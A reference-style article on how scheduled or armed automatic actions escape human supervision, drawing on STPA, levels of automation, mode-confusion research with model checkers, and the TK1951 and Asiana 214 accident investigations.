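# Unmonitored delayed control actions in automated systems: how scheduled automatic changes escape human oversight

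## What a deferred control action is and how it goes unwatched

Many automatic devices and programs store instructions for actions they will carry out later. A heating system stores a programme for the morning, an autopilot stores the altitude at which it will level off, and a cloud computing service stores the date on which it will delete an old account's files. A person could often still notice the action and stop it during the wait, and some accidents and many smaller losses begin when nobody does so.

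In *Control confusion*, Harel describes this problem in a household appliance with a delay-start feature. The appliance had two similar timers, one for how long it should run and the other for how long it should wait before starting. The delay was normally zero. Once, somebody set the delay instead of the running time, and nobody noticed until a week later, when the machine did not do what its user expected. Harel writes that people in this position often call a technician, and that the delay has often run out before the technician arrives. The machine then works normally, and nobody learns what was wrong.

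Much larger systems have the same parts as this small case. The appliance's control unit is the controller, the device or program that decides on and issues changes to a process. The user is the supervisor, the person or team expected to watch the controller and step in when it is about to do harm. The delayed start is a deferred action, one the controller has committed to and will carry out later without a new human command. The action is pending until it is carried out, and the trigger is whatever ends the wait, in this case a timer reaching zero. An indicator is any display, message or record from which somebody could learn of the action, whether or not anyone looks at it.

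The forgotten setting had also changed the appliance's mode, the state that determines what a given input does, so pressing start began a countdown instead of a run. Harel's remedies include showing the remaining time throughout the delay and resetting both timers at the start of every session. Resetting gives the delay an expiry, a limit after which it lapses unless someone renews it.

### Four kinds of trigger

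The trigger of a deferred action determines where a supervisor has to look for it. The most familiar trigger is a clock time. Central heating set to come on at six every morning will do so even when its owners are on holiday, and anyone who opens the programme can see that it will.

Other actions are armed, meaning the controller will act by itself as soon as a stated condition holds. For example, automatic windscreen wipers left on their sensor setting will start sweeping in a car wash. An armed action has no date to put on a calendar, because nobody knows when or whether the condition will be met.

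A deferred action can also take effect when a default term ends. For example, a free trial becomes a paid subscription after thirty days, and the customer may never have thought about the date because the seller's form set it. Much larger systems can also depend on such a term. The private cloud of the Australian pension fund UniSuper was deleted in 2024 when its default term ended.

Finally, a controller may queue a command and carry it out late. If a printer's tray is empty, a document sent to it prints when somebody refills the paper, perhaps the next day. Nobody chose this delay, and by then the sender may no longer need the page, perhaps having printed it elsewhere. Revalidation, which means checking at the moment of execution that the reasons for an action still hold, would catch the stale job, but an ordinary printer does not do this.

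### Where the boundary runs

Many late surprises are delayed effects of actions already taken, not deferred actions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of lecture slides on finding hazards in a design, uses the example of a chemical reactor in which a catalyst starts a reaction that gives off heat, while water provides cooling. If the computer closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open, the heat may take some time to build up, but the computer has already acted. A supervisor who finds out has no pending action to cancel and has to counteract the effect.

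Signal delay alone also falls outside the definition. A command that takes four seconds to reach a lamp over a poor connection is in transit, and no controller is holding it back for a trigger. The distinction is less clear when a device on the network stores the command during an outage and delivers it afterwards. Unlike a command in transit, a queued command could be found and removed before delivery.

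The expiry of a website's security certificate, the file browsers use to check the site's identity, is harder to classify. The certificate expires on a date written into it, which organisations still miss even though they could know it months ahead. This is a dated change but not a deferred action, because no controller decides or does anything to the site on the day. Browsers find the certificate out of date and warn visitors away. However, a program that will renew the certificate automatically next month does have a deferred action pending.

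A machine that is standing still may have a deferred control action pending. A factory robot that has stopped between cycles can look exactly like one that is switched off, but it will move again when a sensor detects the next part. Workers have died after reaching into stopped machines that then restarted.

### Five ways oversight fails

The MIT slides show control as a loop in which a controller sends control actions to a process, receives feedback from it, and keeps a process model, meaning a model of the process's current state. Accidents often occur when that model is wrong. In the reactor example, the computer controls the valves and a human operator controls the computer, so the operator needs a model of the computer too. To be accurate, that model has to include what the computer is about to do.

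The slides list the flaws that can spoil such a loop, among them missing feedback, delayed feedback, inaccurate measurement, missing or wrong communication between controllers, and a process model that is incomplete or incorrect. For a supervisor who ought to catch a deferred action, they come down to five failures. Variations on the delay timer illustrate each of them:

- No indicator exists. The appliance has no display for the delay, and the user can learn of it only by waiting.
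- An indicator exists but reaches nobody. The countdown runs on a panel behind a cupboard door.
- Somebody sees the indicator and does not understand it. The panel reads 3:00, which could be the running time or the delay.
- Somebody understands it too late. The user works out the meaning of 3:00 as the motor starts.
- The indicator shows a false state. The panel reads zero while the old delay is still in the machine's memory.

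It is important to distinguish these failures because fixing one can leave the others in place. A louder signal may help users notice the countdown, but it will not help them understand what 3:00 means. A false indicator is in one respect worse than none, because a careful user who checks the panel becomes more confident without being better informed.

### Alarms and other notifications

A system can send a clear message that doesn't require anyone to act. In process plants such as refineries, the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 reserve the word "alarm" for an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition and requires a timely response. *Alarm Management*, published by the safety consultancy exida, explains this definition. The signal must be meant for the operator, not an engineer or manager, and it must indicate a problem, so a pump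 stopping in normal service does not qualify. exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* gives further examples of what doesn't qualify, such as an event recorded in a database but not shown to the operator, or a notice that a step in an automated sequence has finished.

The same standards family also names the types of non-alarm notifications. An alert concerns an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but does not meet the test for an alarm. A prompt requires a timely response during normal operation, such as granting an authorisation, while a notice requires no timely response. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) defines these types for other people as well as the operator.

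Pending actions don't fit this scheme well. A schedule running as set involves no malfunction or deviation, so the definition may not justify an alarm even when the scheduled action will destroy something valuable. A narrow definition makes sense because operators face floods of alarms, which exida attributes partly to plants using the alarm display to communicate everything the operator needs to know. But it also means that advance warning of a deferred action is likely to appear as a prompt, a notice or a log entry rather than an alarm.

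### Consent, exception and the time to object

How much an unread message matters depends on what the controller does when nobody answers. Under management by consent, the controller acts only after a person approves, so nothing happens if the message goes unread. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person objects in time, so an unread message does not prevent the action. Experiments have compared the two arrangements directly, but the vocabulary for them owes much to an older engineering study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a scale of ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) gives the condensed version that most later writers use, which is in substance as follows:

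| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves (management by consent) |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts (management by exception) |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
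| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Level 6 includes a veto window, which is the time between when a supervisor could first learn of a pending action and when somebody can last stop it. Levels 7 and above do not guarantee this window. If nobody reads the warnings from a system designed for level 6, its supervisor therefore has no more protection than at level 7 or above.

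In the 1978 wording, the computer informed the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the later condensed version allows only "a restricted time to veto". Johnson and colleagues point out that the older phrase presupposes a person who is following the computer's activity at that moment and has some means of stopping it, although the original table includes no stop function. They also recall that Sheridan and Verplank drew up the scale for a single elementary decision. The scale therefore does not describe a controller that holds forty commitments, each with a different date.

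Management by exception began with people managing other people. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces the idea to the late nineteenth century and quotes the management theorist Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that managers should see only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the exceptions. In the 1970s, designers of automated systems adopted the principle and had a computer mark the exceptions instead. Dekker and Woods argue that the list of levels doesn't settle how the supervisor decides when to step in. A supervisor who intervenes early has little evidence to justify taking back control, but waiting for the evidence means taking over a situation that may already be deteriorating. They cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors did not know how their corrections would interact with the automatic ones and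 often left anomalies to escalate. Having a computer flag the exceptions does not remove the difficulty, because somebody must still choose the threshold, and the flag typically comes too early or too late.

A deferred action with a fixed date eases one half of this dilemma because the supervisor knows the deadline for objecting, which is not the case with an armed action. But the date is not evidence that an objection is warranted.

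### The watching that automation leaves to people

Both arrangements need a person who is paying attention at the right time. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people with this work and that they do it badly. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge added that making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

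Her other argument is that a computer can decide faster than a person and take more variables into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no clear basis for accepting or rejecting those decisions. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer an impossible task. She added that in batch processes, where temperatures or pressures have to follow a set course over time, the operator must know what the correct behaviour is, which takes special training or special displays.

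Bainbridge was writing about plants in continuous operation. The argument about attention is stronger for deferred actions, because there may be no changing variable for anyone to notice during the days or months an action is pending. The argument about speed is weaker, because even if a program takes only a millisecond to schedule a deletion for next month, a person could still examine the decision during that month, provided that someone who can follow the reasons learns of it.

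*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three domains and found that Bainbridge's ironies were still present despite faster and more reliable technology. It also found new ones in cloud computing, where cheap capacity can lead to less dependable systems when developers bypass company procedures. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the discipline that studies how people work with technical systems. It argues that human factors tends to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, although few of the discipline's common solutions would work without that variability. This dependence is a reason to be cautious about reading Bainbridge as a case for removing the supervisor.

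### A subject without a settled name

"Unmonitored delayed control action" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term, and the relevant work is spread across fields that use different terms. Aviation researchers study how pilots use the mode annunciator, the cockpit display that shows the autopilot's active and armed modes. System safety researchers study control loops, and machine safety specialists deal with unexpected start-up. Cloud engineers write incident reports about automatic changes, and hospitals deal with orders and devices that run on timers. Researchers have also begun to observe AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that schedule work for later.

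An accident investigation can reconstruct a single missed action minute by minute, but it cannot show how often such actions are missed. An incident database covers many cases but describes each in little detail. A simulator experiment can isolate a cause, but only under artificial conditions. These strengths and gaps depend more on the method than on the field, which is a reason to compare a cockpit accident with a railway accident before comparing either with an experiment.

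## Theory: how a controller's plan and its supervisor's picture come apart

A deferred action can do harm even when every part of a system works as designed. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* bases its account of accidents on systems theory, which studies how parts interact as well as whether each one fails. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Drivers armed the device when they switched off their engines on the ferry, and the ferry's motion then triggered it, so nobody could drive the cars ashore.

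In Leveson's account, harm follows when a supervisor's model of the process or of the controller is wrong. Thomas (2018), in *STPA intro*, says a process model contains the current state of the process, the ways that state can change, and the relationships that must hold among its variables.

A supervisor's model of a process needs to include pending actions, because they are one way its state can change. A pilot who knows only that the aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute has the current state right, but will still be surprised when the autopilot levels off. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues note in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* that a model can be wrong from the start or become wrong because feedback fails to keep it up to date. Deferred actions make the second problem more likely. The process doesn't change when a controller commits to a later action,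 so a supervisor who watches only the process gets no feedback until the action is triggered.

### Four types of unsafe control action

Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), uses this account to look for hazards in a design. The analyst asks when each command a controller can give would be an unsafe control action, meaning one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action and describe the set as provably complete. Their main example is an aircraft's autobrake, which, once armed, applies the brakes when it detects a landing. The last column of this table extends their types to any deferred action.

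| Type | Autobrake example | How a pending action can end up this way |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing the action | The armed autobrake does not brake during the landing roll | Something cancels the action while the supervisor still relies on it |
| Providing the action | It brakes during a normal take-off | The situation changes and the trigger still arrives |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It brakes too long after touchdown | The trigger comes at the wrong time, or before another action that should precede it |
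| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | The action starts correctly but the condition for ending it is wrong |

A deferred action can therefore become any of the four types, although the last applies only to actions that have a duration. Leveson and Thomas note that if the autobrake gave separate commands to start and stop braking, the last type would become a matter of when the stop command is given. Many schedules have separate start and stop commands. Heating that comes on at six and goes off at eight involves two deferred actions, and the second can fail even if the first was right.

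The handbook requires analysts to state the context of every unsafe action, because engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. Unlike an immediate command, a deferred action has two contexts, one when the controller commits to it and another when it executes. A review at commitment examines only the first. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes changes in the process among the reasons a controller's decision-making can become flawed.

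Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work in the worst case. By the same rule, a dangerous pending action stays on the list even when it has a veto window, and the analyst still has to ask whether anybody could use that window.

### Six features that confuse supervisors

Mode confusion occurs when a controller is in a different mode from the one its supervisor believes it to be in. Leveson and colleagues identified six features of a design that can contribute to it, which Rodriguez and colleagues list. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, explain most of them in more detail:

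- Ambiguous interfaces: the same entry means different things in different modes, or one reading on a display stands for several conditions.
- Inconsistent behaviour: similar situations need different handling. In one design that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed, the message "add drag" required the pilot to act, while "reduce drag" required nothing.
- Indirect mode transitions: the controller changes mode without a command from the operator.
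- Operator authority limits: the controller restricts what the operator can do, which may block a manoeuvre needed in an emergency.
- Unintended side effects: an action has a further effect that the operator did not expect, such as a new target value that also changes the mode.
- Lack of appropriate feedback: the operator cannot tell what state the controller is in or what it will do next.

Bishop, Harrington and colleagues have since adapted STPA to look specifically for mode confusion (*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, 2023).

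Indirect transitions are the type of mode change most relevant to deferred actions. Butler, Miller and colleagues, in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, define these as mode changes that happen without crew input. Under this definition, an automatic level-off is indirect even if the pilot requested it ten minutes earlier, because the pilot does nothing at the moment it begins. Any deferred action that changes a mode is therefore an indirect transition. Joshi and colleagues argue that designers cannot eliminate indirect changes without losing the benefits of automation, which leaves them to find the changes and make them visible.

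It is hard to find every indirect mode change in a system. Butler and colleagues gave a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs) the false claim that their model of a flight guidance system had no indirect mode changes. The proof failed, and the steps the program could not complete showed the conditions under which such changes occurred. Joshi and colleagues used a similar method to find every way into one mode that pilots never select directly. They began with nineteen known ways, and the failed proofs revealed two more that people familiar with the specification had overlooked. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) looked for ambiguities in specifications for systems that a driver has to understand, and found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for a clear interface.

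An indirect change does more harm when feedback is also missing. Rodriguez and colleagues describe an aircraft that is descending too fast for a speed limit at a lower altitude. If it is still too fast 750 feet above that altitude, the flight management system displays a message about the speed limit and levels the aircraft. Once the speed has fallen to three knots below the limit, the system clears the message and resumes the descent. The mode annunciator stays the same throughout. The second descent is a deferred action, pending from the moment the aircraft levels off, and the pilot has no display that identifies it. (The researchers based this example on an MD-11 pilot's guide but invented much of the detail, so it is not evidence of a flaw in that aircraft.)

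They suggest adding displays for "stop descent" and "begin descent", which would help the pilot recognise each change as it happened. To prevent the second descent, however, the pilot would need an indicator earlier, while the aircraft was still level. Joshi and colleagues say that operators generally need feedback about pending changes as well as the current state. They proved that in their own model any two states with different modes, including armed ones, produce different displays. This rules out a missing indicator for the modes they compared, but the proof does not cover target values, such as the altitude at which an armed mode will act.

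### The altitude capture that disappeared

The best-known example of these problems came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, describe the event, one of five altitude deviations in the study. After a missed approach, a crew in level flight at 2,100 feet received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The events then ran as follows:

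1. The captain entered 5,000 feet as the target, which armed altitude capture. He also set the autopilot to climb at about 2,000 feet a minute, using its vertical-speed mode.
2. Passing 4,000 feet, he selected a different mode, in which the aircraft climbs at whatever rate keeps its airspeed constant. Altitude capture remained armed.
3. Three seconds later the aircraft was near enough to its target for the autopilot to start levelling off. It switched automatically to a third mode, which flies the level-off, and this switch disarmed altitude capture. The part of the mode annunciator that shows armed modes went blank.
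4. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. The autopilot returned to vertical-speed mode and dropped the altitude target, because capture was no longer armed.
5. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude-hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

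Pilots call this "killing the capture". The captain's explanation was wrong. Capture had armed, and his own input cancelled it. Turning the wheel a fifth of a second earlier would only have changed the rate of climb. In STPA's terms, the pending level-off became a control action that was not provided.

*Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a short breakdown of the event, includes the pilot's glances. He looked at the altimeter, the vertical-speed indicator and the mode annunciator, then reached for the wheel. The mode changed as he reached. He had checked the right display, and it was correct when he looked. No pilot could have read the new display and stopped his hand in a tenth of a second.

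### Comparing the autopilot with the pilot's model of it

Rushby and colleagues proposed a way to find such faults in a design before a crew encounters them. An analyst describes both the autopilot and a plausible version of the pilot's mental model as state machines, meaning sets of states with rules for moving between them. A program called a model checker then runs both through every possible sequence of events and checks whether they ever differ.

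The pilot's simpler model has three states: a capture is active, no capture is active, or the aircraft is holding its altitude. In this model, an active capture ends only when the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot cancels it. The autopilot divides an active capture into two states, depending on whether the capture is armed or the autopilot is already flying the level-off. A good mental model leaves out whatever the pilot doesn't need, so omitting this distinction is a fault only if some sequence of events makes the pilot's prediction wrong.

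Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* turned this into a condition that should always hold: the pilot believes a capture is active exactly when capture is armed or the autopilot is in its level-off mode. The model checker found a sequence of three events that violates this condition.

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Pilot believes a capture is active? | Condition holds? |
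|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | Level-off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

This is the simulator event with its details removed. The search took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer.

Leveson and Palmer had analysed the same case by hand and suggested fixing it by keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its target. When Rushby made that change, the model checker found that pressing altitude hold now disarmed the capture without the pilot expecting it. He corrected this and found a third surprise. If the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel after the level-off had begun, the autopilot would disarm capture but continue levelling off. Unlike the original fault, which removed an action the pilot was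 counting on, this one left an action running that he thought he had cancelled.

Rushby's last change made the autopilot ignore the capture button during the level-off, and the model checker then found no errors. He chose this change for simplicity and said that the best solution was not obvious. But a design can pass one test for mode confusion, as this one does, by adding a feature that another test would flag. Butler and colleagues treat a button that works only in some modes as inconsistent behaviour, and Joshi and colleagues warn that an operator may think an ignored command has been accepted.

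Rushby also added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could flip at any time, and a light that was on exactly when capture was armed. If the pilot used the light to correct this belief before every action, the model checker found no surprise after any of the pilot's actions. However, the model treats looking at the light and pressing the button as a single step, so it excludes a mode change between them, which is what happened in the simulator.

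### When no accurate model is possible

In a second case the pilot could not have had an accurate model at all. Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, examined the autopilot of another widely used aircraft. Suppose it is climbing to 27,000 feet and enters its capture mode at 25,000. As the aircraft passes 26,000 feet, the pilot enters a new target:

| New target | What the aircraft does |
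|---|---|
| 26,500 feet | Climbs to it and levels off |
| 25,500 feet | Descends to it and levels off |
| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit |

The autopilot records the altitude at which it enters capture mode and compares each new target with that figure. In this case, it captures targets above 25,000 feet but not lower ones. Pilots do not know about the recorded altitude, and the cockpit does not display it. In principle, a pilot could watch for the mode change and note the altimeter reading, but Rushby considers this unrealistic in normal flying. He concludes that no model based on the information pilots have can predict the autopilot correctly, and calls the design unacceptable.

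A crew had reported the same surprise in 1989. They were climbing through 26,500 feet towards 27,000 when a controller cleared them to descend to 24,000. The first officer entered the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, by then 28,500 feet. At that rate, the 2,000-foot climb from 26,500 feet would have taken more than six minutes. Rushby suggests a light beside the altitude window that comes on whenever the autopilot is going to level off, which would indicate the pending action itself.

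### What the proofs leave open about pilots

These results depend on what the analyst writes down. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they have stated all the properties that matter, or stated them correctly. Rushby says he does not know how closely his first model matches the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot. The pilot's model is also a guess, based on what a reasonable person might believe.

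Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, point out that real mental models are difficult and expensive to extract, and that they change as people learn and forget. During a task, people also use a reduced model containing only what seems relevant. The paper traces mode confusion to four causes: the user has wrong knowledge of the system, leaves out something that matters to safety, fails to perceive an event, or makes a slip in following an otherwise correct model. Rushby's comparison mainly tests for the first, and his forgetful pilot is a crude version of the last. He acknowledges that the method cannot address excessive demands on a pilot's attention.

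A disagreement found by the model checker therefore shows that a pilot with that mental model could be surprised. It doesn't show how many pilots have that model or how often the sequence occurs, and finding no disagreement doesn't show that real pilots will be safe. Rushby, quoted by Bredereke and Lankenau, defends the method by arguing that most reported surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model can represent them. The second autopilot supports his argument, because its fault doesn't depend on any guess about what pilots believe.

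Under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of mode confusion, users who know that they cannot predict exactly when something will happen are not surprised if it happens at any time within the limits they expect. A supervisor who knows that a deletion will run at some point this month therefore has no mode confusion, but still does not know the date by which to object.

### How much of the notice is usable

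Even a supervisor with a perfect model needs enough time. The following arithmetic is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. Let N be the notice time, from the first appearance of an indicator to the execution of the action. Let D be the time needed to diagnose the problem and S the time needed to stop the action. The usable window is then

U = N − D − S

In the altitude capture example, the aircraft had roughly 900 feet left to climb after the captain turned the wheel, which takes about 13 seconds at 4,000 feet a minute. Once he reacted, levelling off took 500 feet, or at least 7 seconds. This leaves at most about six seconds for somebody to notice and understand the problem.

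For slower systems, suppose the supervisor checks a list of pending actions every τ hours, and that the checks have no fixed relation to when actions appear on it. If U is no longer than τ, the chance that a check falls inside the usable window is U/τ. If q is the chance that the supervisor understands what the list shows, the chance of catching the action is

P = qU/τ

With 24 hours' notice, one hour for diagnosis and half an hour for stopping, U is 22.5 hours. The results are:

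| Interval between checks | q = 1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One week (168 hours) | 13% | 7% |
| One day (24 hours) | 94% | 47% |

If these actions come with a day's notice, a supervisor who checks once a week will miss most of them, even with perfect understanding. Daily checks solve most of that problem, and comprehension then becomes the main limit. q is probably below 1. AeroSafety World (2008) quoted Boeing researchers as finding that some pilots wrongly assume that every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the flight plan.

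The formula rests on assumptions that can fail. Checks and actions often follow the same calendar. If somebody reviews the list every Monday morning, and the system announces deletions every Tuesday and runs them on Wednesday, the chance of catching one is zero, not 13%. Diagnosis can take far longer than an hour if the only person who understands the action is on holiday. An armed action has no fixed execution time, so N is unknown until the condition is met. If D and S together exceed N, there is no usable window, however often anyone checks.

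If U is longer than τ, the supervisor gets more than one chance to catch an action. With two independent checks at q = 0.5, the supervisor would catch 75% of actions. But repeated checks are rarely independent, because somebody who misread an entry on Monday will probably misread it again on Tuesday. The formula also does not fit messages sent directly to the supervisor, because their success depends on when the supervisor reads them rather than on a schedule of checks.

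### How reasons go out of date

More notice increases the chance of catching a bad action, but it also gives a good action time to become a bad one. Suppose that the reasons for a deferred action have a constant 2% chance of lapsing each day. After t days, the share of actions that are out of date is

1 − 0.98^t

This gives 13% after a week, 45% after 30 days and more than 99.9% after a year. So although a longer delay allows more time for review, it also increases the need for revalidation.

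Review cannot fully replace revalidation, because the reasons for some actions will lapse after the last review. With weekly checks and a month's notice, the last useful check comes on average about three and a half days before the action. Even if that check is perfect, about 7% of the actions that pass it will be out of date when they execute. Only a check at the moment of execution would catch them. An earlier check can itself go out of date, as in Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025, when a program checked that a change was still current but applied it after the result was out of date.

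The 2% rate is arbitrary, and in practice the reasons for scheduled actions seldom lapse at a steady rate. A single event, such as the end of a project or the departure of an employee, can invalidate dozens of scheduled actions on the same day. Other reasons, such as a legal duty to delete records after seven years, may hold for the whole period. An out-of-date action is not always harmful. Switching off a server that somebody has already removed does nothing, but switching off one that another team has started using could be serious.

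## Accident investigations in aviation, rail and spaceflight

Accident investigators can often use flight data and cockpit recordings to reconstruct, to the second, what a real crew saw and did. A model checker cannot show this, although it can find a sequence of events that would surprise a plausible pilot. One particularly detailed reconstruction is of a Turkish Airlines flight that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009. Its autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, had carried out an action meant for landing while the aircraft was still at 2,000 feet.

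### Turkish Airlines 1951: an action triggered too early

Flight TK1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed while approaching Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009, killing the three pilots in the cockpit, a member of the cabin crew and five passengers. The first officer was flying and still learning the airline's routes, the captain was also his instructor, and a safety pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes two automatic systems using different height readings.

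A 737's autothrottle closes the thrust levers just before touchdown, in a mode called "retard flare". The mode is in effect armed whenever the pilots use the autothrottle on approach and have extended the flaps far enough. It triggers when the radio altimeter, which uses radio signals to measure height above the ground, reads below 27 feet. On this flight the left altimeter read −8 feet and marked the value as usable. The autothrottle uses the right altimeter only if the left one signals a fault, so it closed the levers far above the runway. Meanwhile, the autopilot was using the correct height from the right altimeter. It kept following the glide path, the ideal line of descent to the runway, and kept raising the nose to stay on it as the speed fell.

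| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:15–10:23 | Landing gear warnings sound four times for no apparent reason. The captain remarks "radio altimeter". |
| 10:24:09–10:24:23 | The crew starts the descent from 2,000 feet. The mode annunciator changes to RETARD and the thrust levers close. |
| 10:24:36 | The safety pilot mentions a radio altimeter failure, and the captain confirms it. |
| 10:24:46 | The aircraft reaches the glide path from above, at about 1,300 feet. |
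| 10:25:10 | The crew selects full landing flaps at about 900 feet. |
| 10:25:23 | The speed falls below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet. |
| 10:25:47 | The stall warning starts at about 460 feet, with the speed near 107 knots. |
| 10:25:56 | The thrust levers go fully forward. |
| 10:26:02 | The flight data recording ends. |

RETARD was on both pilots' displays for about 100 seconds before the stall warning, by the board's round figure. The clock times in its narrative give between 84 and 98 seconds. Other signs that something was wrong appeared later:

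| Indicator | Time available before the stall warning |
|---|---|
| RETARD on the annunciator | About 100 seconds |
| Thrust levers still at idle after the selection of full flaps | About 40 seconds |
| Speed below the selected value | 24 seconds |
| Nose higher than normal for an approach | About 15 seconds |
| Flashing amber box around the speed | 9 seconds |

Before the descent, the crew had no chance to veto the automatic action, because nothing in the cockpit showed that the altimeter fault was about to trigger it. Once RETARD appeared, they could have overridden it within seconds by holding the thrust levers forward, switching off the autothrottle or starting a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away).

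The crew had little reason to suspect the fault at first. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up close to the runway without clearing it to a lower altitude, so it had to descend steeply and slow down at the same time. Idle thrust is normal in such a descent. For about 75 seconds the aircraft did what the crew wanted, so they could have detected the fault from its behaviour only by noticing that something had not changed. The board considers this very difficult for people. It also cites research from the 1990s that found pilots do not actively look at annunciator messages, and simulator experiments have since examined this more closely.

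The board says it is not clear why nobody noticed the falling speed in the last 24 seconds. The captain and first officer were working through a landing checklist they had started late, and the safety pilot was dealing with messages to and from the cabin crew. At one point the captain read out the altitude, 500 feet, from the right side of his display, while the left side, at the same eye level, showed a speed about 19 knots too low.

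A pilot who did read RETARD might still not have understood it. Boeing's pilot manuals and training did not explain that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter, so a crew flying with the right autopilot could reasonably assume that a fault on the left did not matter. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch commented on the draft that RETARD also appears during an ordinary type of descent. The Dutch board left this out because crews use that type of descent at higher altitudes, and RETARD then changes to ARM after ten seconds.

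The mode was still active when the stall warning began. The first officer pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward, but the captain then took control and the autothrottle pulled them back to idle. One of the pilots switched off the autothrottle, but the levers stayed at idle for another seven seconds. Simulator tests showed that immediate full thrust would have saved the aircraft.

The board made eleven recommendations. It asked Boeing to make the altimeters more reliable, and American and European regulators to ensure that the autothrottle responded better to wrong height readings. It asked all of them to assess an audible low-speed warning. Other recommendations concerned stall training, fault reporting and air traffic control. From 2006, new 737s with another make of autothrottle already had a partial remedy, software that allowed retard flare only if the two altimeters agreed to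 within 20 feet. This check is a form of revalidation. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use the software, and tests during the investigation showed that it did not always prevent the fault.

### Asiana 214: an action that never came

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. In this case the pilot was relying on an automatic action that did not happen. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) gives the following sequence:

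1. The crew managed the descent badly and was well above the glide path five nautical miles from the runway.
2. To descend faster, the flying pilot selected a different autopilot mode. The altitude set on the control panel was higher than the aircraft, so the autopilot began a climb instead.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. This changed the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.
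4. At 500 feet the speed had just reached the correct 137 knots but was still falling. The levers were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700.
5. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were low and slow. They started a go-around only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

The 777's autothrottle can normally activate automatically and add thrust when the speed falls too low, and the flying pilot expected it to do so. This protection does not work in HOLD mode. As in the altitude capture event in the simulator, the pilot's own input had prevented an automatic action he was counting on.

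The annunciator showed HOLD for the rest of the approach, a little over a minute, but neither the two pilots at the controls nor the observer behind them noticed the change. HOLD indicates only the state of the thrust levers, so a crew that read it would still have needed to remember that it implied the protection was missing.

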